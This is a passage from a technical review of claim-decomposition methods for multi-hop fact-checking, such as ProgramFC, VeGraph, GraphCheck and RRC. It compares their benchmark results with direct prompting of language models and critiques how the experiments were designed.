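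Huang and colleagues give the example of a true claim that the man who produced the album *Arabia Mountain* co-wrote a song that Lily Allen sang. GraphFC identified the song as "Littlest Things" and the man as Mark Ronson, then confirmed that Ronson co-wrote it. For comparison, they tested a method that splits the claim into ordinary sentences. It checked whether "the man" produced *Arabia Mountain* without knowing who he was, judged this false, and so rejected the claim.

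The number of unknowns in a triple doesn't measure how much the triple narrows the search. Lily Allen has recorded many songs, so her name alone leads to "Littlest Things" only if the documents at hand are about that song. The album's producer is a much narrower clue. Both triples contain one unknown, so GraphFC orders them at random. The rule wouldn't settle the Tall Birds example either, because the triples about Tall Birds and Issaquah have one unknown each. Ordering by unknowns still helps on average. Scores dropped when Huang and colleagues removed it, especially on four-hop claims.

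### Verify-in-the-Graph: asking again

Verify-in-the-Graph (VeGraph), a system by Pham and colleagues, can rephrase a question when a search fails. It uses Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for every step. The model first writes the claim as triples with placeholders, much as in GraphCheck, and software groups the triples by the unknown they share. For each group, the model picks one or more triples that seem enough to identify the unknown and writes a question from them. The system then searches Wikipedia, and the model either names an entity or returns no answer.

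If a question gets no answer, the model receives the failed question in the next round and writes a new one, possibly from other triples. If the answer is a name, the system replaces the unknown with it throughout the graph, which may make the other unknowns easier to find. The process stops when no unknowns are left or after five rounds. The system then takes the triples that no successful question used, turns them into sentences, and checks each sentence with another search.

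One HOVER claim shows why rephrasing helps. It says that the creator of *The Borowitz Report* wrote a TV show starring Pāvels Gumennikovs, and that Joseph Marcell played the butler in the show. In the first round, the model asked which show stars Gumennikovs and Marcell and found nothing, but another question identified the creator as Andy Borowitz. In the second round, the model asked which TV show Borowitz wrote and got *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*. The check on Gumennikovs then failed, and the system correctly rejected the claim.

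The first question probably failed because it contained the false part of the claim. A checker has no way to identify the false details in advance, so a query that includes every detail will often include a false one. GraphCheck puts every triple about an entity into its query, whereas VeGraph can leave some out. In the Borowitz example, the system also wrongly judged it false that Marcell starred in *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*, where he played the butler, Geoffrey, but this error did not affect the verdict.

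Most of the benefit comes from the first round. On four-hop claims, macro-F1 was 43.6 with no rounds, 54.8 with one, 57.3 with two and 58.6 with five. Given the small sample, the later gains may be partly due to chance. The method also needs more language model calls and searches than ProgramFC. For four-hop claims, it averaged about ten calls and 5.6 searches, compared with five calls and 4.0 searches for ProgramFC.

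Pham and colleagues also counted how often each system tries to identify an entity. On four-hop claims, ProgramFC averaged 1.6 attempts per claim and VeGraph 3.1. About 70 percent of VeGraph's attempts returned a name, or roughly 2.2 names per claim. Even if all of ProgramFC's attempts succeeded, it would identify fewer entities than VeGraph, which suggests that its programs often leave a latent entity unidentified and pass the description to `Verify` instead.

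### Searches that find the wrong thing

A sub-question can omit words that the search needs. One HOVER claim describes Emery as a ghost town near a city close to the Ohio Turnpike. Codex's program for it starts with the question "Which state is Emery located in?" Utah and South Dakota also have places called Emery, and the question doesn't distinguish them from the ghost town. The whole claim would have been a better query, since it contains the words "ghost town" and "Ohio". A later step checks whether "Emery is a ghost town" with a new search, so the two steps could retrieve evidence about different towns, and the program would not show the mismatch.

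VeGraph made a similar mistake with a claim about an actress whose first drama film was *Friday Night Lights* and who later appeared in a 2014 crime thriller directed by McG. The actress is Amber Heard. Llama 3 generated a question only about who made her drama debut in *Friday Night Lights*, and the answer was Connie Britton, who appears in both the film and the later television series. Starting with McG's thriller would have narrowed the search to its cast. VeGraph generates a new question only when it gets no answer, so the wrong name stayed in the graph.

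Pham and colleagues examined 50 wrong verdicts from each hop group. They attributed 37 percent of the errors on two-hop claims, 53 percent on three-hop claims and 45 percent on four-hop claims to failures in identifying entities, the most common type of error in all three groups. These percentages can't come from 50 cases with one error each, so the researchers may have counted some cases under more than one type.

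Sometimes no entity fits the description because the description is false. One claim gives the professions of the host of a 2012 documentary about anti-Semitism. The documentary first aired in 2007, and its host was Judy Woodruff. The method that splits claims into sentences left the year out of both sentences, so it judged the host to be a journalist and a writer and accepted the claim. GraphFC kept the year in its triple, found no matching host and correctly rejected the claim. In ProgramFC, a `Question` step about the host of the 2012 documentary could easily return Woodruff's name, and no later step would check the date.

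Both GraphFC and VeGraph reject a claim when they can't identify an entity. This works when the description is false, but they also reject true claims whenever the search misses the right article.

Another way to deal with a failed search is to retrieve more text. *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code* (Sun, Shi and colleagues) describes a question-answering system that also writes programs of small search steps. When a step returns "unknown", the system searches again with more documents, which happens for about 20 percent of queries. A step that returns a name, such as "Connie Britton", would not trigger the second search.

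## What the original ProgramFC experiments measured

Pan and colleagues presented ProgramFC in 2023. In their main experiment, they compared its macro-F1 scores with those of seven other systems on the HOVER validation claims and FEVEROUS-S. Every system judged the claims once with gold evidence and once in the open-book setting. They also tested some of the systems without any documents in a smaller experiment.

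### Seven baselines and twenty examples

The seven other systems are baselines, run for comparison. Pan and colleagues wanted a method that works when labeled claims are scarce, so they allowed each system only 20 examples per dataset.

The researchers trained two general language models, BERT-FC and LisT5, on the 20 claims. The results of such a short training run depend heavily on chance, so the researchers repeated it ten times and averaged the scores. Three other baselines had already been trained on a similar task with much larger datasets. RoBERTa-NLI was trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. DeBERTaV3-NLI was trained on 885,242 labeled pairs of texts from FEVER and four inference datasets. MULTIVERS, which can read long evidence, was trained on FEVER.

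The remaining baselines are direct prompting with FLAN-T5 and with Codex. ProgramFC combines these two models, so the experiment also shows how each performs on its own.

The limit of 20 training examples strongly affects the ranking. With gold evidence, BERT-FC scored between 51 and 53 on the three HOVER groups, barely above chance. *Mining the Explainability and Generalization* (2024) reports HOVER scores of 79.57 for BERT-FC and 82.12 for LisT5, compared with 70.65 for ProgramFC. The first two systems were presumably trained on far more than 20 claims. ProgramFC's lead over them in the 2023 experiment therefore applies only when labeled data is scarce.

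### The same FLAN-T5 with and without a program

The most informative comparison is between ProgramFC and direct prompting with FLAN-T5, because both use the same model to process the evidence. ProgramFC adds a program generated by Codex, a vote when five programs are used, and separate searches in the open-book setting.

| Test | Direct FLAN-T5 | One program | Five programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER 2-hop, gold | 73.69 | 74.10 | 75.65 |
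| HOVER 3-hop, gold | 65.66 | 66.13 | 68.48 |
| HOVER 4-hop, gold | 58.08 | 65.69 | 66.75 |
| FEVEROUS-S, gold | 90.81 | 91.77 | 92.69 |
| HOVER 2-hop, open-book | 69.02 | 69.36 | 70.30 |
| HOVER 3-hop, open-book | 60.23 | 60.63 | 63.43 |
| HOVER 4-hop, open-book | 55.42 | 59.16 | 57.74 |
| FEVEROUS-S, open-book | 63.73 | 67.80 | 68.06 |

With five programs, ProgramFC beat direct prompting in all eight tests. The largest gain was 8.67 points, on four-hop claims with gold evidence, which is the 14.9 percent relative improvement mentioned earlier. Pan and colleagues report average improvements of 6.0 percent with gold evidence and 4.5 percent in the open-book setting. These are also relative, and correspond to 3.8 and 2.8 points. Their 6.7 percent improvement on open-book four-hop claims comes from a single program, while the averages come from five. With five programs, the gain on those claims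 is 4.2 percent, or 2.3 points.

On the shorter HOVER claims, those with two or three hops, a single program beat direct prompting by less than half a point in both settings, which is well within the range of chance. Most of the gain on these claims came from the vote. Pan and colleagues describe no vote for direct prompting, so it is unclear how much FLAN-T5 would have gained if they had asked it the whole question several times in different wordings and taken the majority answer.

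On four-hop claims with gold evidence, a single program added 7.6 points, and voting across several programs added only one more. The single program's gain is about five times the standard error of a four-hop score, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. FLAN-T5 apparently has trouble combining facts from four articles in one call, and the program gives it only smaller questions to answer.

ProgramFC's gain over direct prompting on four-hop claims is much smaller when the system has to search. When search results replaced the gold documents, the score for direct prompting fell 2.7 points and the score for ProgramFC with five programs fell 9.0. The gain shrank even though searching step by step improved recall most on four-hop claims. Direct prompting's score had less room to fall because it was already close to chance. A program can also fail at any step whose search misses the right article.

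On the open-book four-hop claims, a majority vote of five programs scored 1.4 points lower than a single program. The difference may be due to chance, but voting also lowers accuracy on claims that most programs get wrong. If five programs err independently, their majority is right about 68 percent of the time when each has a 60 percent chance of being right, but only about 32 percent of the time when each has a 40 percent chance. There are probably many claims that most programs get wrong when the evidence is incomplete.

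FEVEROUS-S claims are easy to verify when the documents are provided, and even direct prompting scored 90.81. Without the documents, the score of ProgramFC with five programs fell by almost 25 points, so finding the evidence is the main difficulty. ProgramFC's lead over direct prompting was larger in this setting, at 4.3 points. The prompt for this dataset contains no example of looking up an unnamed person or thing, so the gain probably comes from searching for each part of the claim separately.

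### The other six baselines

The other six systems scored as follows:

| Test | BERT-FC | LisT5 | RoBERTa-NLI | DeBERTaV3-NLI | MULTIVERS | Codex, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER 2-hop, gold | 53.40 | 56.15 | 74.62 | 77.22 | 68.86 | 70.63 |
| HOVER 3-hop, gold | 50.90 | 53.76 | 62.23 | 65.98 | 59.87 | 66.46 |
| HOVER 4-hop, gold | 50.86 | 51.67 | 57.98 | 60.49 | 55.67 | 63.49 |
| FEVEROUS-S, gold | 74.71 | 77.88 | 88.28 | 91.98 | 86.03 | 89.77 |
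| HOVER 2-hop, open-book | 50.68 | 52.56 | 63.62 | 68.72 | 60.17 | 65.07 |
| HOVER 3-hop, open-book | 49.86 | 51.89 | 53.99 | 60.76 | 52.55 | 56.63 |
| HOVER 4-hop, open-book | 48.57 | 50.46 | 52.40 | 56.00 | 51.86 | 57.27 |
| FEVEROUS-S, open-book | 51.67 | 54.15 | 57.80 | 58.81 | 56.61 | 62.58 |

ProgramFC with five programs had the highest score in seven of the eight tests. The exception was two-hop claims with gold evidence, where DeBERTaV3-NLI scored 77.22 and ProgramFC 75.65. With a single program, ProgramFC would have had the highest score in only four tests, so its results depend partly on taking a vote across the five programs.

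Pan and colleagues attribute DeBERTaV3-NLI's success on two-hop claims to its extensive training on simpler claims, but this training helped less on longer ones. With gold evidence, DeBERTaV3-NLI's score fell by 16.7 points between two-hop and four-hop claims, while ProgramFC's fell by 8.9. In the open-book setting, the drops were 12.7 points for DeBERTaV3-NLI and 12.6 for ProgramFC. The evidence that programs work better on long claims is therefore much stronger when the right documents are supplied.

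The researchers also compared ProgramFC with the average of all seven baselines and reported leads of 10.38, 11.37 and 14.77 percent on two-hop, three-hop and four-hop claims. They concluded that the method becomes more effective as claims get deeper. These percentages match the gold-evidence scores if each gap is divided by ProgramFC's own score. In points, the leads are 7.9, 7.8 and 9.9, so the lead does not grow between two and three hops. The average also includes BERT-FC and LisT5, which did little better than guessing.

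When asked directly for a verdict on four-hop claims with gold evidence, Codex scored 5.4 points higher than FLAN-T5, which is about 60 percent of ProgramFC's gain over FLAN-T5. ProgramFC still scored 3.3 points higher than Codex on those claims, but only half a point higher when both had to search for evidence. A user with access to Codex could therefore get a good part of the benefit on long claims by asking it directly for the verdict.

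### Small models with a large planner

Pan and colleagues repeated the gold-evidence comparison on HOVER with five sizes of FLAN-T5, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Direct prompting scored much worse as the model shrank, while ProgramFC's scores fell less. On four-hop claims, ProgramFC with the 80-million-parameter model scored about as well as direct prompting with the 11-billion-parameter model.

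This suggests that much of the difficulty in verifying a long claim is working out what to check. Once Codex has split the claim, even a small model can often judge a statement such as "James Cameron was born in Canada" from a text that mentions his birthplace.

The complete system still needs a large model, because Codex writes every program. The result is useful to someone who can pay for one call to a large model per claim and wants to run the remaining steps on a small one. The 11-billion-parameter model was also a weak baseline, since direct FLAN-T5 scored only 58.08 on these claims in the main experiment, about eight points above chance. And because the researchers supplied the gold documents, the experiment doesn't show whether an 80-million-parameter model would work with ten paragraphs of search results, most of them irrelevant.

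### Checking claims from memory

In the closed-book experiment, the models had no documents. BERT-FC, LisT5 and the three models previously trained on inference or fact-checking were left out because they had learned to judge claims only together with evidence. Pan and colleagues replaced them with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and tested it with four prompting methods. Two were direct prompting and chain-of-thought prompting. The others were zero-shot chain-of-thought, which asks for step-by-step thinking but gives no examples, and Self-Ask, in which the model writes and answers its own sub-questions before giving a verdict.

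| System | HOVER 2-hop | HOVER 3-hop | HOVER 4-hop | FEVEROUS-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, direct | 56.51 | 51.75 | 49.68 | 60.13 |
| InstructGPT, zero-shot chain-of-thought | 50.30 | 52.30 | 51.58 | 54.78 |
| InstructGPT, chain-of-thought | 57.20 | 53.66 | 51.83 | 61.05 |
| InstructGPT, Self-Ask | 51.54 | 51.47 | 52.45 | 56.82 |
| Codex, direct | 55.57 | 53.42 | 45.59 | 57.85 |
| FLAN-T5, direct | 48.27 | 52.11 | 51.13 | 55.16 |
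| ProgramFC | 54.27 | 54.18 | 52.88 | 59.66 |

Chain-of-thought prompting scored highest on two-hop claims and FEVEROUS-S, and ProgramFC scored highest on three-hop and four-hop claims. Pan and colleagues suggest that long free-form reasoning goes wrong in unpredictable ways and that programs are more stable. The scores are weak evidence for this, because ProgramFC's leads over chain-of-thought are only 0.5 and 1.1 points, less than the standard error. The chain-of-thought baseline also uses a 175-billion-parameter model, which should store far more facts than ProgramFC's FLAN-T5. This may explain why it did better on the shorter claims.

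FLAN-T5 offers a fairer comparison, since it also answers the questions in ProgramFC. When FLAN-T5 answered from memory, the program raised its score by 6.0 points on two-hop claims, 2.1 on three-hop claims and 1.8 on four-hop claims. With gold evidence, the gain was largest on four-hop claims. One likely reason for the difference is that a longer program needs more correct answers from memory. Another is that FLAN-T5 without a program scored unusually low on two-hop claims, below chance.

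Pan and colleagues write that chain-of-thought scored an average of 2.7 points higher than direct prompting, but the difference in their table is 1.4 points. The 2.7 appears to be a relative percentage. Their prompt for zero-shot chain-of-thought puts "The answer is:" right after the request to think step by step. This may have led InstructGPT to answer immediately without writing out any reasoning, so the method's low scores may be weak evidence of how well it works.

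None of the HOVER scores in the table reaches 60. The BERT model that Jiang and colleagues trained without evidence had an accuracy of 63.7 percent. ProgramFC did only about as well in the open-book setting, where it used a search engine. Its HOVER scores there with five programs average 63.9 when weighted by the number of claims in each group. The comparison is rough, because BERT's figure is an accuracy and BERT learned from many more than 20 examples, but it shows that the open-book results leave a lot of room for improvement.

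### The cost of running programs

Pan and colleagues report that ProgramFC takes four to five times as much computing time as direct prompting, but they don't specify whether that is for one program or five. The program for the *Interstellar* claim calls Codex once and FLAN-T5 three times, so the figure could plausibly be for one program. If so, checking a claim with five programs would take roughly 20 to 25 times as long as direct prompting, unless the programs run in parallel. On two-hop claims, ProgramFC with five programs outscored direct prompting by 2.0 points with gold evidence and 1.3 points with search.

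### What the design leaves open

Every `Question` and `Verify` step in these experiments ran on a version of FLAN-T5, which checked long claims poorly without a program. The size experiment showed that programs help weaker models more, but that doesn't mean they would help a model that can already combine four articles in a single call. ProgramFC's small margin over Codex on open-book four-hop claims gives some reason to doubt it.

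The ProgramFC paper gives two sizes for FLAN-T5, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, so anyone who repeats the experiment has to guess which model to use. The discrepancy doesn't make the comparison with direct prompting unfair, because both methods used the same size.

The claims all came from Wikipedia-based datasets, and their wording usually shows how to split them. On their conference poster, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of examples can't teach a planner to split every real-world claim. The poster lists both Codex and GPT-3.5 as planners, but the published scores are for Codex alone, so they don't show how much the results depend on the planner.

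Nobody can now repeat the experiments exactly, because OpenAI has withdrawn two of the models they used. Its *Deprecations* page lists two shutdown dates for the Codex model that wrote the programs, March 2023 and January 2024, and January 2024 for the InstructGPT model used in the closed-book experiment. Researchers who re-run ProgramFC, as Jeon and Lee did, need a different model to write the programs, so any change in the score may come from that model or from the rest of their setup.

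Others copy the 2023 scores instead. In their results table for GraphFC, Huang and colleagues list exactly the original single-program scores for ProgramFC on HOVER and FEVEROUS. Against the five-program version, GraphFC's lead would be 0.3 to 2.8 points smaller in seven of the eight tests and 1.4 points larger on open-book four-hop claims.

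## Programs compared with a single prompt to a stronger model

In the 2023 experiments, programs helped FLAN-T5 most on long claims, which it checked badly in a single call. Asking Codex directly also raised the scores on those claims. Since then, several teams have compared programs, or other ways of splitting a claim, with direct prompting on newer models. Their results conflict, partly because few teams gave both methods the same model and documents.

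### A better planner for the same small reader

Jeon and Lee re-ran ProgramFC with GPT-4o writing the programs. The 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 still answered every question and checked every statement, and the same FLAN-T5 handled direct prompting. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well GPT-4o judges a claim in one call. It shows whether a much better planner makes programs worthwhile for a small reader. These are the macro-F1 scores, with a last column for a hybrid of the two methods:

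| Test | Direct | One program | Five programs | Direct first, then five programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER 2-hop, open-book | 73.24 | 70.04 | 70.29 | 69.76 |
| HOVER 3-hop, open-book | 61.29 | 61.33 | 61.82 | 61.24 |
| HOVER 4-hop, open-book | 59.74 | 59.00 | 60.19 | 61.42 |
| EX-FEVER 2-hop, open-book | 70.65 | 72.37 | 72.63 | 73.11 |
| EX-FEVER 3-hop, open-book | 65.28 | 64.35 | 65.06 | 67.55 |
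| HOVER 2-hop, gold added | 77.59 | 71.52 | 70.73 | 69.70 |
| HOVER 3-hop, gold added | 66.82 | 64.74 | 65.50 | 62.66 |
| HOVER 4-hop, gold added | 63.22 | 63.99 | 63.79 | 59.85 |
| EX-FEVER 2-hop, gold added | 89.04 | 84.53 | 84.71 | 85.15 |
| EX-FEVER 3-hop, gold added | 84.84 | 78.94 | 80.02 | 81.18 |

In the open-book setting, five programs scored about half a point higher than direct prompting on three-hop and four-hop HOVER claims, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored three points lower on two-hop claims. With the gold documents added to the search results, direct prompting did clearly better on two-hop claims and on EX-FEVER, whose claims stay close to the wording of their sources.

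The 8.7-point gain that Pan and colleagues measured on four-hop claims with gold evidence shrank to 0.6 points. Direct prompting rose from 58.08 in 2023 to 63.22, although it now also had to read some irrelevant text, while ProgramFC fell from 66.75 to 63.79. GPT-4o is far more capable than Codex, so bad programs were probably not what held ProgramFC back in 2023.

Each direct prompt included five documents, while each program step used ten, as in the original setup. In the open-book setting, the extra documents give the programs more chances to find the right article. With gold documents added, the difference probably favors direct prompting. For a four-hop claim, which has four gold documents, the direct prompt included those four and one other, while each program step used the same four and six others.

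Jeon and Lee's own system, GraphCheck, splits claims into triples and tries identifying the unnamed entities in several orders. Using the same FLAN-T5 with gold documents added, it beat direct prompting by 0.9, 2.1 and 3.4 points on two-hop, three-hop and four-hop HOVER claims. In the open-book setting, it scored 3.9 points lower than direct prompting on four-hop claims. Splitting claims this way helped this small model when it had the evidence.

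When FLAN-T5 had no documents, five programs beat direct prompting on all five groups of claims, by 0.8 to 5.9 points, but the HOVER scores were only 52 to 54.

### Direct first, program second

Jeon and Lee also combined the two approaches. Their hybrid first asks FLAN-T5 for a verdict on the whole claim. If the answer is "supported", the system returns it and stops. If the answer is "not supported", the system runs the program, or whichever other splitting method it uses, and returns that verdict instead:

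verdict = (direct prompting supports the claim) or (the program supports the claim)

A direct verdict of "not supported" can mean that the claim is false or that the search missed an article, so the hybrid checks the claim again only after that verdict. For ProgramFC with five programs, this raised the open-book score on four-hop claims from 60.19 to 61.42 and slightly lowered the scores on shorter HOVER claims. With gold documents added, it lowered all three HOVER scores, and the four-hop score fell to 59.85, below either method alone.

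A hybrid can do worse than both of its methods because the "or" accepts a false claim whenever either method does. Suppose two methods are each right on 70 percent of a balanced set of claims, and their errors are independent. If both lean toward rejecting, accepting 60 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, the hybrid accepts 84 percent of true claims and 36 percent of false ones, and its accuracy rises to 74 percent. If both lean toward accepting, accepting 80 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones, the hybrid accepts 96 percent of true claims and 64 percent of false ones, and its accuracy falls to 66 percent. Programs probably reject many true claims when the search misses articles, and fewer when all the documents are available, which fits the pattern in the table.

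Jeon and Lee give a different explanation, that direct prompting makes up for missing articles with what the model learned in training. Their closed-book results count against this, because direct FLAN-T5 without documents scored between 48.9 and 51.5 on HOVER, no better than guessing, so it has little knowledge of these facts.

In the published open-book results for the hybrid that uses GraphCheck as its second stage, direct prompting accepted 1,985 of the 4,000 HOVER claims, and 64 percent of those verdicts were right. The second stage re-examined the other 2,015 and changed 327 verdicts to "supported". About 222 of these changes were right and 105 were wrong, a net gain of 117 correct verdicts, or 2.9 percentage points of accuracy.

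Nearly all of that gain came from longer claims. On two-hop claims, the second stage corrected about 52 verdicts and spoiled 46. On three-hop claims it corrected 117 and spoiled 40, and on four-hop claims it corrected 53 and spoiled 19.

The hybrid can't catch a false claim that direct prompting has accepted, because the program never runs on it. There were about 706 such claims, more than half of the hybrid's 1,310 wrong verdicts. Even a perfect second stage would have left the accuracy at 82 percent. Because the hybrid gives only rejected claims a second check and accepts the rest after a single call, it is a poor choice for anyone mainly worried about accepting false claims.

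### The same model on both sides

A fairer test of splitting gives one model the whole claim in one condition and the parts of the claim in the other. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectFact*, came close to this with GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. All systems received the gold documents. The table gives macro-F1 on HOVER and on the EX-FEVER claims labeled as supported or refuted:

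| System | Model that reads the evidence | HOVER 2-hop | HOVER 3-hop | HOVER 4-hop | HOVER, all | EX-FEVER, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | FLAN-T5 | 64.23 | 56.39 | 54.19 | 56.41 | 67.64 |
| Direct | GPT-4o-mini | 76.72 | 73.10 | 68.89 | 74.11 | 74.45 |
| ProgramFC | FLAN-T5 | 76.32 | 68.85 | 64.96 | 69.31 | 80.98 |
| HiSS | GPT-4o-mini | 75.45 | 65.10 | 66.02 | 68.21 | 78.61 |
| Factcheck-GPT | GPT-4o-mini | 75.33 | 67.84 | 67.31 | 71.34 | 78.96 |
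| StepByStepFV | GPT-4o-mini | 77.86 | 73.42 | 69.87 | 74.53 | 79.68 |
| BiDeV | GPT-4o-mini | 80.08 | 74.57 | 69.95 | 75.19 | 79.66 |

On HOVER, prompting GPT-4o-mini directly beat ProgramFC by 4.8 points overall. The lead was 0.4 points on two-hop claims and about four points on longer ones, where the program had helped most in 2023. On EX-FEVER, ProgramFC was ahead by 6.5 points. Both comparisons are between different models, however, because ProgramFC used FLAN-T5 to read the evidence and, according to Zhao and colleagues, Codex as the planner. It is unclear how they obtained programs for EX-FEVER from Codex, which OpenAI had withdrawn by January 2024.

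The methods in the last four rows use the same model as the direct prompt, GPT-4o-mini, so comparing them with it shows the effect of splitting more directly. On HOVER, HiSS, which splits a claim and checks each part, scored 5.9 points lower than direct prompting, and Factcheck-GPT, which runs a fine-grained checking pipeline, scored 2.8 points lower. StepByStepFV, originally built for medical claims, matched direct prompting. BiDeV, in which several model instances with different roles clear up vague references and filter the evidence, scored 1.1 points higher. Its lead shrank from 3.4 points on two-hop claims to 1.1 on four-hop claims. On EX-FEVER, all four methods beat direct prompting by four to five points.

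Zhao and colleagues' system, ReflectFact, splits the claim and re-checks each intermediate result. It beat direct prompting with the same model by 4.4 points on HOVER and 9.3 on EX-FEVER. Without the re-check of its reasoning steps, its lead on HOVER fell to 4.0 points on two-hop claims, 0.7 on three-hop claims and 1.1 on four-hop claims, so most of its advantage on the longer claims came from that re-check.

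The direct scores in such tables are less reliable than they look. Three teams have run FLAN-T5 directly on two-hop HOVER claims with the gold documents provided. Zhao and colleagues got 64.23, Pan and colleagues got 73.69, and Jeon and Lee got 77.59 even with irrelevant documents mixed in. The 13-point spread for nominally the same method is larger than almost any gain these papers report from splitting claims.

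The EX-FEVER results have a similar problem. Jeon and Lee's FLAN-T5 scored 89.04 on two-hop claims and 84.84 on three-hop claims when prompted directly, while GPT-4o-mini scored 80.10 and 72.11 in Zhao and colleagues' tests. It's unlikely that a 3-billion-parameter model from 2022 is that much better than GPT-4o-mini at checking claims against Wikipedia. The two teams may have tested different parts of EX-FEVER, or the prompt for GPT-4o-mini may have made it reject too many true claims. In either case, the lower scores for direct prompting on EX-FEVER are weak evidence that splitting claims helps.

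Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, ran direct prompting and ProgramFC on the same model, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download. Their table also includes GPT-3.5 results under "original settings", which they did not re-run. The scores are accuracies, in percent:

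| Test | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, ProgramFC | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, ProgramFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER 2-hop | 56.29 | 64.76 | 72.56 | 66.84 |
| HOVER 3-hop | 57.60 | 62.85 | 61.70 | 55.35 |
| HOVER 4-hop | 48.28 | 59.45 | 59.57 | 52.60 |
| EX-FEVER 2-hop | 65.85 | 68.42 | 81.03 | 71.60 |
| EX-FEVER 3-hop | 64.01 | 66.08 | 73.02 | 62.40 |

With Qwen3-8B, the program scored higher than direct prompting in all five comparisons, by an average of 5.9 points and by 11.2 points on four-hop claims. With GPT-3.5, direct prompting scored higher in all five, by an average of 7.8 points. The simplest explanation is that programs help weaker models but hinder stronger ones. This fits the 2023 experiment with different sizes of FLAN-T5, in which the smaller models gained more from programs.

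The Qwen3-8B baseline is suspiciously low, though. On four-hop claims it did worse than chance. On two-hop claims its accuracy was 56.29, while Zhao and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 76.09 by prompting Qwen3 directly, apparently with the same 8-billion-parameter version. They supplied the gold documents, whereas Bu and colleagues say their direct prediction uses retrieved evidence. This difference in evidence probably explains only part of the 20-point gap, since FLAN-T5 lost less than five points on two-hop claims when Pan and colleagues replaced gold documents with search results. If a better prompt raised the Qwen3-8B baseline by ten points, the program's advantage would disappear.

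Splitting the work within a single call did not help these models. Bu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to write out the pieces of evidence, the intermediate conclusions and the links between them before giving a verdict. Its average accuracy fell from 58.4 to 54.0 percent, and that of the larger Qwen3-14B fell from 58.6 to 53.4 percent.

Pham and colleagues ran ProgramFC on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to compare it with their own system, VeGraph. Their table has no row for direct prompting. The closest baseline splits the claim by chain-of-thought prompting and checks the parts in turn, without first identifying the unnamed people. It matched a single ProgramFC program on two-hop and three-hop claims and scored 7.8 points lower on four-hop claims. With 200 claims per group, even that gap could be partly due to chance. Because both methods split the claim, the comparison does not show whether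 Llama 3 needed any splitting.

Pham and colleagues tested ProgramFC with a much larger model than FLAN-T5 and a better search system, which re-ranks the results of the keyword search. With five programs, it scored 71.48, 65.88 and 53.21 on the three HOVER groups, compared with open-book scores of 70.30, 63.43 and 57.74 in 2023. The larger reader thus brought no clear improvement, which suggests that something other than the reading of individual passages limits the method.

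GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Qwen3 are all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. None of these studies tested a current frontier model both with a program and with a single prompt containing the whole claim. Their results provide little evidence about how the two methods would compare on such a model, and the trend from weak to strong readers gives no reason to expect a large gain from programs.

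### The case against splitting

The main argument against splitting a claim is that it creates new statements, which can be wrong. A wrong name from one step, for example, misdirects the next search. Sun, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate*, argue that this noise, not weak reasoning, limits such systems. One of their examples is a true claim that an actor who starred in *East/West* was also a director and appeared in a comedy with Anatoly Ravikovich. The actor is Oleg Menshikov, but BiDeV's decomposition linked him to an unrelated man named John Hanson.

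Their system, RRC, keeps the claim whole and does the extra work on the evidence:

1. Entity-recognition software picks out up to three names in the claim, and a keyword search runs for each.
2. A language model discards irrelevant results and condenses the rest into one short paragraph about the claim.
3. The model judges the whole claim against this paragraph and states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.
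4. If the confidence is below a threshold (0.90 for HOVER, 0.85 for FEVEROUS-S), the model reviews its own reasoning and gives a second verdict.

In the *East/West* example, the model first rejected the claim with a confidence of 0.7, although the paragraph it was given mentioned the film both men appeared in. The review corrected the verdict.

RRC doesn't look up unnamed entities, so on the *Interstellar* claim it would probably miss Christopher Nolan's article, just as a single search does.

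Sun and colleagues compared RRC with several splitting methods on DeepSeek-Coder, a language model trained largely on program code, and with BiDeV on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. All the tests were open-book:

| System | HOVER 2-hop | HOVER 3-hop | HOVER 4-hop | FEVEROUS-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, ProgramFC | 69.78 | 60.27 | 56.41 | 65.59 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, BiDeV | 67.85 | 62.03 | 58.87 | 68.61 |
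| DeepSeek-Coder, RRC | 69.33 | 63.98 | 60.95 | 72.55 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, RRC without review | 65.19 | 61.69 | 60.53 | 69.57 |
| Qwen3-32B, BiDeV | 64.41 | 60.74 | 56.58 | 66.92 |
| Qwen3-32B, RRC | 65.77 | 61.24 | 60.48 | 69.83 |
| Qwen3-32B, RRC without review | 62.34 | 59.25 | 56.71 | 65.48 |

RRC beat ProgramFC on three of the four tests, by up to seven points, without splitting claims. However, much of its lead over BiDeV comes from the review step. Without it, RRC on Qwen3-32B was behind BiDeV on three tests and level on the fourth. A splitting system could add the same review to its final verdict, so the comparison mixes the effect of splitting with the effect of checking twice. Sun and colleagues also chose the confidence thresholds using scores on these datasets, which probably inflates RRC's results a little.

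The paper did not test plain direct prompting on either model. Its main table copies the direct scores for Codex and FLAN-T5 from the 2023 results. In another test, replacing the separate searches for each named entity with one search for the whole claim lowered the HOVER scores by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, but lowered the FEVEROUS-S score by nine points. The benefit of several searches therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

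An earlier test, in *MiniCheck* (2024), checked sentences written by language models against a source document. The test set has about 13,000 claims from ten datasets. A model split each claim into "atomic facts", usually two to four, and a checker judged each fact against the document. The claim counted as supported only if every fact passed. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on supported claims and accuracy on unsupported claims.

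Splitting claims raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy only from 75.3 to 75.6 percent. For seven smaller specialized checkers, the change ranged from −3.3 to +1.2 points, and three got worse. *MiniCheck* concludes that the extra step should not be used until it clearly improves accuracy.

That conclusion applies to a narrower task than ProgramFC's. The team assumed that a single document can settle each supported claim, so the test contains no claim like the one about Cameron and Nolan. They add that splitting a claim may still be necessary to find the evidence, even when it isn't necessary to judge the claim.

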